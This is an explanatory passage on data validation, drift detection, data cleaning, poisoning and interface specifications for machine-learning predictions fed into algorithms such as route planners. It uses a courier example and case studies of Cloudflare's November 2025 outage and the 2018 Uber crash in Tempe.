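A label is the known answer attached to a training case, here the time a trip actually took. Live data have no labels yet, so only training data can have wrong ones. The other defects can occur in both live and training data. A fault in the live feed spoils predictions while it lasts, but a fault in the training data changes the model's parameters, so predictions stay wrong until somebody finds the bad records and retrains the model.

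When the same defect is in both the training data and the live data, the model may have learned to cope with it. Suppose a supplier has always written a speed of 0 for closed roads, and the model has learned to predict very long travel times for them. The supplier then starts leaving those cells empty, which is arguably cleaner, and the courier's software fills them with the average speed. Because the model learned from the zeros, it now predicts ordinary travel times for closed roads, and vans start heading for them.

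Many systems also store their live data and train on them later. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. An engineer at a firm that retrains its model every day reorganises some code and accidentally sets one input to −1, an error code, for part of the traffic. The model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate. The next day those records become training data, and the training code accepts them because −1 is a valid whole number. Once the model has trained on them, repairing the feed is no longer enough to remove the error.

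Practitioners say that trouble of this sort is common. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, East and West Africa and the United States, for uses such as cancer detection, loan decisions and catching wildlife poachers. They use the term *data cascade* for a chain of events in which a data problem compounds and later causes harm. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a single project. These figures are self-reported and count anyone who had ever experienced a cascade, so they do not measure the share of systems affected at any one time. The interviewees also worked in fields where good data are scarce, so a firm with its own vans and sensors may do better, though it would be unwise to assume so.

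### A feed that changes its units

Suppose the courier buys its motorway speeds from a supplier, and the supplier switches from km/h to mph without notice. For simplicity, assume the software predicts travel time by dividing the length of the road by the reported speed. A car doing 60 mph is travelling at 97 km/h, but the software reads 60 km/h, so it predicts 10 minutes for a 10 km stretch that takes about 6.2. The reported speeds are all positive and 60 km/h is an ordinary speed, so they pass a range check.

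If this supplier covered every road, all the predicted times would rise by the same factor of 1.609. Dijkstra's algorithm would still return the same routes, but the predicted arrival times would be too late, and customers would notice the vans turning up early. But the supplier covers only the motorways. Suppose a city road runs parallel to the motorway and takes 8 minutes. The planner compares that with the 10 minutes predicted for the motorway and chooses the city road, so each van loses 1.8 minutes.

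Nobody has much reason to complain, because the van takes the 8 minutes the system predicted. A dashboard comparing predicted with actual times would show excellent accuracy. The firm's own GPS traces could have exposed the error, but they no longer include the motorway because the vans have stopped using it.

### Checking the data before the model runs

Google's data-validation system, described in Zinkevich and colleagues' paper, starts with a schema, a written description of what each column should contain: its type, whether it may be empty, and which values it may take. The system proposes a schema based on statistics from a first batch of data, and an engineer corrects it. For the courier, the proposal might allow speeds from 0 to 143 because 143 was the highest value in the batch. The engineer would raise the limit to perhaps 200 and add that the unit is km/h, which no program can infer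 from the numbers alone.

The system then checks each new batch against the schema. When a batch breaks a rule, the system reports the anomaly, and the engineer decides whether to fix the data or change the schema, since a new kind of value may be legitimate. The system can also use the schema to test the training code, by generating artificial records that follow the schema's rules and running the code on them. This can expose assumptions that nobody wrote down. If the code takes the logarithm of a column and the schema allows zeros there, the artificial records will include a zero and the code will fail in the test, before a real zero arrives.

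Type and range rules would not have caught the change to mph, so the system also compares whole distributions. TensorFlow (2018), Google's open-source machine-learning project, published a version of the validator that lets engineers set drift limits in the schema and checks successive versions of the training data against them. The validator also looks for *training/serving skew*, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

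#### A drift test in numbers

One measure that Google's system uses is the largest change in the share of any single value. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares in the old data, and q₁, q₂ and so on are those in the new data, the distance is

d(p, q) = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|, taken over all values i.

The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any one category's share of the data. Speeds are continuous, so the courier first sorts them into bands. Suppose that in the training data 5% of motorway readings are below 40 km/h, 15% are from 40 to 80, 70% are from 80 to 120, and 10% are from 120 to 140. After the switch to mph, each number is about 62% of what it was. If the speeds are spread evenly within each band, the shares become 14%, 80%, 6% and 0%. The largest change is in the 40-to-80 band, from 15% to 80%, so the distance is 0.65. If the distance between two ordinary days has never exceeded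 0.05, an alarm set at 0.1 will go off on the first day after the switch.

A conventional significance test would flag much smaller changes. With a million readings in each batch, a change in one band from 15% to 15.2% is four standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference. That difference is too small to matter to couriers, and an engineer who gets such alarms every morning will soon ignore them. The distance for the same change is only 0.002, well below the limit of 0.1. The limit is also easy to understand, since it means that no band's share may change by more than ten percentage points.

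But the test can miss faults that affect only part of the data. If one motorway sensor in ten switches to mph, the share of readings in the 40-to-80 band rises from 15% to 21.5%, and the distance is 0.065, which is still under the limit. Running the test separately for each supplier and group of sensors catches more of these faults but also raises more alarms, including false ones. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that improved precision (the share of alarms that point to a real fault) by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method in a case study at one large technology company.

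The test also detects a change without identifying its cause. Recorded speeds drop in a snowstorm, but they also drop when the units change from km/h to mph. To tell the two apart, the engineer can divide today's speed on each road by its usual speed. Snow slows some roads more than others, so the ratios vary, while a change of units puts nearly every ratio close to 0.62.

#### Repair, quarantine and records of both

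When a check fails, the software can repair the values or quarantine them, so that the model cannot use them until somebody has examined them. Repair makes sense when the cause is known and the correction is exact, as when multiplying by 1.609 converts the motorway speeds from miles to kilometres per hour. The true snow depth cannot be recovered from a reading of 999, so that reading belongs in quarantine, and the model has to use a nearby sensor or a forecast instead.

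Either way, the software should keep the original value and log what it changed, when and under which rule. A repair can later cause errors itself. If the supplier goes back to km/h, the courier's correction will turn 97 km/h into 156, and the 10 km stretch will appear to take 3.8 minutes. With a log, an engineer can find the rule, remove it, and recompute the affected records before the next training run.

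### When cleaning helps

Experiments on whether cleaner data give better models have had mixed results. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) cleaned one type of defect at a time in 14 real data sets, using methods that ranged from filling in an average to recent research software. They trained seven common types of classifier, such as decision trees and logistic regression, and compared the results with and without cleaning. They repeated each of the 1,204 comparisons on 20 random splits into training and test data, and counted a difference only if it passed a statistical test corrected for the large number of tests.

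| What Li and colleagues cleaned | Better | No significant change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent names, such as "CA" and "California" | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Cleaning did harm when the cleaning software made mistakes. Programs that looked for duplicates often matched records about different things, and deleting one of them lost information. Filling in a missing value means guessing it, and sophisticated guesses did not do better than simple ones. HoloClean, a statistical system that infers the most likely value from the rest of the table, improved the model in 38% of its comparisons with deleting the incomplete rows. Filling numerical gaps with the median and other gaps with the most common entry did so in 64%.

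Correcting wrong labels helped less than the overall result suggests. Correcting them in the training data helped in only 19% of comparisons. Correcting them in the test data helped in 75%, but this mostly changed how the predictions were scored, since they are scored against the test labels. Li and colleagues also had only one data set with real labelling errors, about clothing. In the others, they introduced errors by flipping 5% of the labels in one or all classes. On the clothing data, automatic correction made the model worse in 9 of 14 comparisons, and labels corrected by people gave a better model than the best automatic method. People also did better than automatic methods at filling in missing values on the one data set where Li and colleagues tried it. On three data sets with inconsistent names, rules written by people did not do significantly better or worse than automatic methods.

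The effect of cleaning varied more between data sets than between types of model. *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) suggests this is because what counts as an error differs from one data set to the next. For example, a van at 0 km/h for ten minutes is suspicious on a motorway but normal at a loading bay. Li and colleagues suggest trying several cleaning methods and keeping the one that works best on held-back validation data. This stopped outlier cleaning from harming the model, but the method chosen for removing duplicates still made the model worse in three of eight cases.

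*CleanML* covers classification, but the courier's model predicts a quantity. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested that kind of prediction on properties of materials, using the sort of values that software extracts from scientific papers. These can be wrong by a factor of ten, much like values with mixed-up units. With error-free data, the model's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.35 on average. When 15% of the records contained errors, several layers of checks and a repair for the factor-of-ten mistakes brought accuracy back to within about 3% of the error-free result.

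The same checks did slight harm on error-free data. The layer that compares each record with a model's prediction still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them made the predictions a little worse. At an error rate of 5%, only 55% of the flagged records were wrong, compared with 85% at an error rate of 15%. The paper recommends having a person review the records this layer flags and never deleting them automatically. This fits the *CleanML* results well. Repairing a known fault is usually worthwhile, but a program that removes whatever looks unusual will sometimes remove accurate records of unusual events, such as a snowstorm.

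### Random noise and systematic error

Many engineers would object that this is too much trouble, because modern models tolerate noisy data. For random noise they have a point. Suppose each speed reading is off by about 10 km/h, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, independently of the others. The average of 100 readings is then off by about 1 km/h, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.1. In general, if each of n readings has a random error of typical size σ and a constant error b, the expected squared error of their average is

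b² + σ²/n.

More data shrink the second term but not the first. The change to mph makes b about 37 km/h on a road where cars travel at 97 km/h. A million readings have that same error, just as one does, and a model trained on them will reproduce it closely.

Even random noise averages out only when the same quantity has been reported more than once. In the materials study, taking the median of all reported values for each material gave almost no protection, because most materials had only one reported value. A robust loss, a training objective that gives less weight to records whose values are far from the model's prediction, recovered about half of the lost accuracy when 15% of the records were wrong, but almost none when 30% were.

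Noise in a model's inputs does more harm than noise in its labels. Suppose real speeds vary between trips by about 20 km/h and the sensor adds a random error of about 10 km/h. A straight line fitted to these data will have only 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8 times the true slope, however many trips there are. That flatter line is the best choice for predictions from the same noisy sensor. But if the city installs better sensors, the model's predictions will change by a fifth too little whenever speed changes, until the firm retrains it.

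Li and colleagues tested the objection directly by comparing the best cleaned model with a three-layer neural network trained on uncleaned data. With wrong labels, cleaning won in 11 of 13 cases. With outliers it won in two of four and lost in one, and with duplicates it never won. A small network from 2019 is weak evidence about current models, some of which have more protection built in. TabPFN v2, which *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines, is a network pretrained to make predictions on tables it has never seen. Before it predicts, it rescales every column and adds a flag for each empty cell, but it does not flag a missing value recorded as 0. Rescaling can also spread an error to sound records. If 99 temperatures are 10 degrees and the hundredth is a placeholder of 999, the column's average rises to about 20, and all the correct readings fall below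 it.

### Records planted on purpose

An adversary can choose errors so that they do not average out. *Poisoning* means adding records to the training data to change the resulting model. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from perturbation, in which the attacker alters a live input, for example by adding faint noise to an X-ray until the model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. It notes that neither attack requires breaking into anything. Anyone whose data the system collects can attempt one, just as any driver can report an accident to the courier's traffic feed.

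The harm from bad training data depends on what happens to the model's output. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When 8% of the training records were malicious, the recommended dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients, and no later step compared it with a correct dose.

Poisoning does less harm in a learned index, where the search among the real keys corrects a bad prediction and the lookup is only slower. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of such attacks. It explains that an index is unusually sensitive because one planted key moves every later key up by one position, which changes the right answer for many records.

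Suppose ten records have keys 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. A straight line, position = key/10, predicts every position exactly. Adding four records with keys between 50 and 55 moves the records from 60 onwards up by four places but leaves those up to 50 where they were. Even the best straight line now has a maximum error of 1.64 places, so an index with a permitted error of one place needs two line segments instead of one.

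Kornaropoulos and colleagues raised the error of individual models inside an index up to 3,000-fold, but they did not measure how much longer look-ups took, because the fast code for the original index was not public. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) did measure look-up times, in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, and found far smaller effects. They tested the PGM-index, which limits its error by adding segments, on data sets of 200 to 800 million keys. They assumed an attacker who knows all the keys and can add 10% more before the index is built. Look-ups took at most 1.22 times as long as before, compared with at most 1.03 times when the same number of extra keys were random. The classical B+-tree hardly slowed down.

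Memory use worsened more than speed did. On most of the real data sets, the index grew to between 1.5 and 7 times its former size, and on one, where the index had been exceptionally compact, it grew 120-fold. The guarantee on the maximum error held throughout.

The timing of an attack also matters. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) attacked ALEX, a learned index that accepts insertions while it runs. Keys planted before the index was built slowed look-ups by at most 3%, within measurement noise. Keys inserted in batches afterwards made look-ups up to 2.8 times slower, because each batch forced the index to split and rebuild parts of itself. The tests used at most about a million keys, so the factor may differ on a larger database. By the end, attackers who could inspect the index's internal structure had little advantage over those who inserted keys at random. Jue therefore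 suggests that ordinary growth or a data migration could put similar stress on an index.

Removing outliers is a poor defence here because the most damaging keys can sit right beside legitimate ones, as Sato and colleagues show. Adding spare capacity in advance would use up the memory that the learned index is meant to save. For now, an engineer has to weigh the memory saved against less predictable performance. On one set of 800 million keys from Amazon, the poisoned index took up about a sixth of the memory of the B+-tree, so a firm that can tolerate somewhat slower look-ups may still prefer it.

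## Specifying what passes between the model and the algorithm

Checks on incoming data protect the model, but the classical algorithm needs protection too, because its input is the model's output. Many systems pass each prediction on as a plain number. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) warn against this, arguing that a prediction should carry information about the model that produced it and how other software should use it.

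Suppose the courier's model outputs 8 for a road. The planner's programmer has to guess whether this means minutes, whether it is an average or a best case, whether it applies to this morning or last Tuesday, and which model produced it. A wrong guess raises no error, because the planner accepts 8 whatever it means.

Sculley and colleagues call a bare number a "smell", a programmer's word for a sign of a deeper design problem. This is a subjective indicator drawn from their experience with live systems. They don't say what the right interface for a prediction would be, and they remark that machine learning has no basic abstraction as successful as the relational database.

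A number alone can leave out information needed to interpret it, as Cloudflare's bot score shows. Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.score*, the reference entry for people who write blocking rules, gives the type as "Number" and the range as 1 to 99, with low scores for bots and high scores for humans. Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a longer page, adds that a score of 0 means the system did not evaluate the request, not that the visitor is safe or human.

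The longer page also explains that several detection methods write to the same field. A model predicts the probability that the visitor is human, and software maps this to the scale. Separate pattern-matching checks give a score of 1 to requests that are certainly automated, and occasionally a 29 to automated traffic that Cloudflare is still assessing. A 29 can therefore be either a model's estimate or a code for an unfinished assessment, and a rule that uses only the score treats both the same way.

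Even the direction of the scale can confuse people. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025), a copy of a Cloudflare status notice from October, attributes wrongly flagged visitors to "increased bot scores". On the documented scale, a higher score means the visitor looks more human. The writer presumably meant that the scores had become more bot-like, and therefore lower.

### What to write down

The table lists what a specification has to fix, with possible entries for the courier's travel times.

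| Item | Entry for the courier | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Type | A decimal number or a separate "no prediction" marker | Text or an error code in place of a time |
| Unit | Minutes | The planner reads seconds as minutes |
| Range | From the road's length divided by its speed limit up to 180 | A negative or absurd time |
| Size limit | One value per road, at most 5,000 roads | A file too large for the planner's memory |
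| Meaning | The average time for vans that enter the road at the stated moment | The planner adds up numbers that do not add |
| Confidence | A second number: the time that nine vans in ten will beat | A guess for an empty lane looks as firm as a forecast for a busy motorway |
| Model version | A name and a training date | Nobody can tell which model caused last night's delays |
| Age | The time of the prediction, and an expiry 15 minutes later | Last night's times steer this morning's vans |
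| Stability over time | Two weeks' notice before any change of meaning | Another team's correction stops working |
| Missing value | The planner uses the road's usual time for that hour | The planner treats a 0 as a real time |

A program can check the type, range, size, version and age of every batch as it arrives. To check the meaning and the confidence, somebody has to collect real travel times over many trips and compare them with the predictions.

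The usual question about a score is whether it can be read as a probability. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the requests it scores 0.8 turn out to be human. Cloudflare derives its score from a probability but does not promise that a score of 29 means a 29% chance that the request is human. If it did, a site that blocks requests with that score would know that about 29 in every 100 of them come from people.

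Dijkstra's algorithm adds up travel times, so a model that accurately predicts the median time for each road can still be unsuitable for this planner. Suppose a route has four roads, and each takes 5 minutes on 80% of days and 15 minutes on the others, independently of the rest. The median for each road is 5 minutes, and the four medians add up to 20. But all four roads are clear on only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of days, and on the other 59% the trip takes at least 30 minutes. The average for each road is 7 minutes, and the sum of 28 is the correct average for the whole trip. Averages add up correctly even when delays on different roads tend to occur together, but medians and other percentiles generally do not.

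#### When the model improves

Improving a model can make the system worse if other software already corrects for the model's errors. Suppose the courier's model predicts times that are 25% too high, and the team that sends arrival times to customers has learned to multiply them by 0.8. For a trip that takes 40 minutes, the model predicts 50 and the customer is told 40. If the modelling team then fixes the error, the model predicts 40, but the other team's software still multiplies by 0.8, so the customer is told 32 minutes and waits 8 minutes longer than promised.

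Sculley and colleagues describe the same danger for a model that takes another model's output as its input. They propose keeping a versioned copy, so that the receiving team can use the old output until it has thoroughly tested the new one. They acknowledge that the copy may become outdated and that somebody has to maintain several versions at once.

Cloudflare instead warns customers in its documentation that frequent retraining of its bot model can shift scores, and advises them to review their rules from time to time. If a customer's rule blocks every score below 30 and retraining moves visitors with an unusual browser from 33 to 28, the rule starts to block them, although nobody has edited it. Frequent retraining helps against new bots, but each customer has to notice when an old threshold no longer suits the new scores.

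Sculley and colleagues call systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge *undeclared consumers*. The modelling team can't warn them about changes because it doesn't know they exist. For example, the courier's billing department might find the file of travel times and start setting prices from it. If the modelling team later adds a 10% safety margin to every road, the routes stay the same, because every route's total time rises by the same proportion, but customers pay more. Access controls prevent this by requiring each new user to ask for permission, which also gives the modelling team a list of people to notify.

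#### Code that enforces the specification

Dijkstra's algorithm needs one non-negative number per road and does not use a version number or an expiry time. A short program between the model and the planner can read the full record, enforce the specification and pass on only the numbers, so the planner and its proof don't have to change.

For the courier, this program first rejects any batch that is too large, out of date or from a model version it does not recognise. It then replaces any value that is missing or outside the road's range with that road's usual time for that hour. It also counts the replacements. If it normally replaces 2% of the values but today replaces 40%, the model or its data feed has probably failed, even though each replacement may look sensible. The program should then reject the whole batch and alert an engineer.

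### A negative travel time

The choice of replacement value matters more than it seems, as a map with three junctions, A, B and C, shows. The van has to get from A to B. The direct road takes 2 minutes, the road from A to C takes 5, and the model predicts −4 minutes for the road from C to B.

As in the earlier delivery example, the negative link makes Dijkstra's algorithm close a junction too early. It closes B at 2 minutes and returns the direct road, although the path through C totals 5 − 4 = 1 minute.

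On the real map, the direct road is better, because just reaching C takes 5 minutes. Bellman–Ford, which accepts negative times, would return the supposed 1-minute path and send the van through C. The algorithm whose precondition failed gives the better route here, but only by luck.

Many programmers would clamp the prediction, replacing any negative value with zero. This makes every number non-negative, which restores the precondition, so the proof applies. Now suppose the road from A to C takes only 1 minute and the link from C to B truly takes 9. The model again predicts a negative time for the link, and the software clamps it to 0. Dijkstra's algorithm correctly finds the shortest path by these numbers, which goes through C and takes 1 + 0 = 1 minute. The van actually takes 1 + 9 = 10 minutes instead of 2.

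| Time used for the link from C to B | Predicted time through C | Route chosen | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clamped) | 1 minute | Through C | 10 minutes |
| 6 (length divided by speed limit) | 7 minutes | Direct | 2 minutes |
| 9 (true time) | 10 minutes | Direct | 2 minutes |

Zero is the worst allowed replacement for a negative prediction, because a shortest-path algorithm picks the route with the lowest total. Clamping to zero therefore makes a road most attractive where the model has most clearly failed. It also removes the minus sign, which was the only visible evidence of the failure.

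A model that can output only positive numbers has much the same weakness. An engineer can, for example, train the model to predict the logarithm of the travel time and then take the exponential, which is always positive. But if the model is as wrong as before, it may predict 0.1 minutes for the link, and the van will still go through C.

The table's middle row uses a physical limit. If the link is 6 km long and the speed limit is 60 km/h, a law-abiding van needs at least 6 minutes. This is enough to keep the van on the direct road here, but it is still optimistic. If the direct road took 8 minutes, the planner would compare 8 with 7 and choose the route that takes 10. The link's usual time at that hour is a better substitute, and the limit is more useful for detecting bad values than for replacing them.

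The software could also remove the link from the map until a sound prediction arrives. That is safe as long as other roads lead to the same places. If the link is the only road to a customer, removing it breaks the condition that Dijkstra did state in 1959, that a path must exist, and the planner finds no route.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

An interface fault interrupted a large part of Cloudflare's network for about three hours in November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed report the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019.

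Cloudflare's proxy, the program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on to customers' websites, runs a model that scores each request using about 60 features, traits that help distinguish bots from people. The proxy reads the list of features from a file. A database query regenerated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version quickly to its whole network to keep up with new kinds of bot.

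At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of work to make it more secure and reliable. The query requested the columns of a table with a given name but did not specify which database to look in. Until then, the query had access to only one database, named "default". After the change, it could also access the underlying tables in a second database, so it returned many columns twice.

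These duplicate rows went into the feature file. To save time, the proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, and the new file exceeded its fixed limit of 200 features. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling the original 60 features would give only 120, so the number of entries must have more than tripled.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new proxy checked the number of features and found an error. Its programmers had not written code to handle that error and had instead used `unwrap`, a command in the Rust programming language that crashes the program if an operation returns an error. Visitors received an error page instead of the website.

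The old proxy kept running but failed to compute the scores properly and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Low scores mean bots, so customers' rules that blocked low scores treated every visitor as a bot. Customers on the old proxy whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, also found that the failures were concentrated among services that used bot management.

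For a while, only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query, which ran every five minutes, might produce a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again. Internal faults rarely behave like that, so the engineers at first suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

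They halted production of new files at 14:24 and had distributed an older, working version by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. For part of the outage, most users could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page depended on another service that had failed. Customers whose rules were blocking visitors may have been unable to turn those rules off there.

The new proxy crashed on the file, and the old proxy's zeros were not judgements about the visitors, so the failure did not come from a wrong prediction. A more accurate or retrained model would have failed in the same way. Each part's behaviour also had a reasonable explanation. The database returned accurate information about the tables its users could access, and the limit of 200 protected the proxy's memory. The people who wrote the query had assumed that only one database would ever return results, and the proxy's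 programmers had assumed that a file from their own company would always fit within the limit.

A check for duplicates would have caught the bad file before it left the database. The first repair Cloudflare listed was to check configuration files from its own systems as strictly as files from users.

#### How a zero reached the rules

The old proxy's failure is harder to prevent than a crash, because 0 is a number and any rule can compare it with another number. One rule in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, a guide to writing such rules, blocks every request with a score below 30 unless it comes from a known good bot. This rule also blocks people whose requests the model never scored, because those requests carry a 0. In another pair of rules, one blocks requests with a score of exactly 1 and the other sends requests with scores from 2 to 29 to an extra test. Neither rule matches a 0, so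 an unscored request gets past both, whether it comes from a person or a bot.

The same placeholder can thus shut out every human visitor on one site and let in every bot on another, depending on how each customer's rule compares the score. In April 2026, five months after the outage, the guide still contained the rule for scores below 30. Zeros are normally rare in customers' traffic, and a customer can avoid the problem by also requiring a score of at least 1. A separate "not computed" marker would be safer, because a rule could not accidentally compare it with 30, and each customer would have to decide how to handle unscored requests.

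### Failing stale, open or closed

The size limit detected the bad file on 18 November. What the new proxy lacked was a planned response. A specification therefore has to state what happens after a check fails, and engineers have three common terms for the choices:

- A system *fails stale* if it continues with the last good value.
- It *fails open* if it continues without the failed part, so that requests go through unchecked.
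- It *fails closed* if it stops, so that nothing goes through.

The new proxy failed closed, although nobody had chosen that behavior for a bot filter. Some unwanted bots usually harm a website less than losing all its visitors, but failing closed is the better choice for a login service. Cloudflare's own login service, Access, also broke down that day. Most users who tried to log in received an error page, and none of them reached the protected application without a successful login.

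Failing stale often does the least harm, but only while the old value is still roughly accurate. A bot filter with an hour-old list of features may miss the newest bots but will still catch the rest. The courier can plan with travel times from ten minutes ago, but not with last night's, so the specification needs an expiry time. Once the travel times expire, the courier's planner could fail open, by using each road's usual time instead of a forecast, or fail closed, by issuing no routes until the forecast returns. Failing open is clearly better for parcels, because a slightly slower route is better than no route.

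Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished its repairs after more than two quarters of work. The bot system now keeps its old file if it receives one it cannot read, and if no old file is available, it fails open, letting traffic through. Cloudflare's engineers also reviewed its other important products and chose a response for each kind of failure.

Cloudflare also now releases most configuration changes in stages, using a new internal tool, Snapstone, which monitors for errors and reverses a change that causes trouble. It has banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and an AI system reviews code for breaches of this and similar rules. The ban addresses the habit of assuming that inputs will always be valid. Cloudflare found this assumption behind both the first outage and a second one, on 5 December 2025, which involved a different programming language and a different mistake.

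Cloudflare claims that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible, since any one of several repairs would have helped, but the claim comes from the company itself. Each stage of the release also gives a new kind of bot a little more time on the sites that get the file last. This delay matters because attackers change their methods quickly, which is why Cloudflare sent the file out every few minutes.

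Failing stale also depends on detecting the fault. On 3 December 2025, according to another status notice that IsDown copied, some customers saw more blocked traffic because of an incorrect bot score of 1. That score is within the permitted range and is the strongest sign of a bot, so no check on type, range or size would have rejected it. Monitoring for a sudden rise in the share of requests with that score might have revealed the fault, just as counting zeros can reveal a broken speed sensor.

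### The Tempe crash of 2018

An older and much more serious case involved values that changed too often. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the events from the car's own data. Uber changed the software afterwards, and the report is not evidence about today's driverless cars, but few other records show an interface failure in such detail.

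The car's perception software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The next step predicted the object's path from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from its tracking history, the places where the software had already seen it. If the class changed, the software ignored the tracking history when making the new prediction.

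The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
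| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software tracked the woman until the impact but never predicted that she would walk across the road. A person at an ordinary walking pace covers about 4 metres in 3 seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. A few successive positions would have shown her sideways movement, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate her speed without them, so it treated her as stationary.

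This is the same mistake as with the clamped travel time and the old proxy's bot score. The software replaced an unknown speed with zero, which happened to suggest the least danger, because an object standing still beside the car's path is not an obstacle.

An emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the planner could no longer steer around the woman. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the car did not alert the operator, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene. By the end of it, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

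The specification should separate an object's identity from its class. Each object needs an identifier that stays the same when its class changes, and the prediction step should store the object's past positions under that identifier. The specification must also state that the class may change several times a second. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the tracking history of a reclassified object. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That figure comes from Uber and covers all its changes together, so it does not show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

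The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road, because she had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause, rather than the lost history. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The classes were also part of the problem. Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. If it had consistently done so, it might have predicted her path from her observed speed.

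Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

According to Volvo and Uber, Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's driving software could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. A specification of the brake interface would have had to include that rule. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving.

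## Working out what a prediction error costs

A predicted travel time can meet its specification and still be wrong. How much harm the error does depends on how the algorithm uses the prediction.

Suppose two routes to a customer take 20 and 22 minutes. One model predicts 40 and 42. It is 20 minutes off on both routes, but the planner still chooses the faster one and the van loses no time. A second model predicts 22 and 21. It is off by only 2 minutes and 1 minute, but the planner chooses the slower route and the van loses 2 minutes.

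*Regret* measures this loss. It is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. Write c for the true costs, ĉ for the predicted costs, w\*(ĉ) for the decision that the algorithm makes from the predictions, and c(w) for the true cost of a decision w. Then

regret = c(w\*(ĉ)) − c(w\*(c)).

The first model's regret is 20 − 20 = 0 and the second's is 22 − 20 = 2. As Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) explains, multiplying every prediction by the same positive number never changes the regret, although it can make the predictions very inaccurate.

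### Which errors matter

A short calculation explains both results. Let t₁ be the true time of the best route and t₂ that of the route the planner chose, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors, predicted minus true. The planner chose the second route because its predicted time was no longer than the first's:

t₂ + e₂ ≤ t₁ + e₁, and therefore t₂ − t₁ ≤ e₁ − e₂.

The left side is the regret, which is therefore at most the difference between the two errors. The first model's errors are both 20 minutes, so they cancel. The second model's errors are 2 and −1 minutes, so the bound allows a regret of up to 3 minutes.

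Errors on roads that both routes share also cancel, but errors on the other roads can add up. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) warns that small errors can cause large regret when two decisions are nearly equal. In route planning, small errors cause large regret only when there are many of them. If each route has 50 roads of its own, and the model overestimates travel time by 0.1 minutes on each of those roads in one route and underestimates it by 0.1 minutes on each in the other, the regret can reach 10 minutes.

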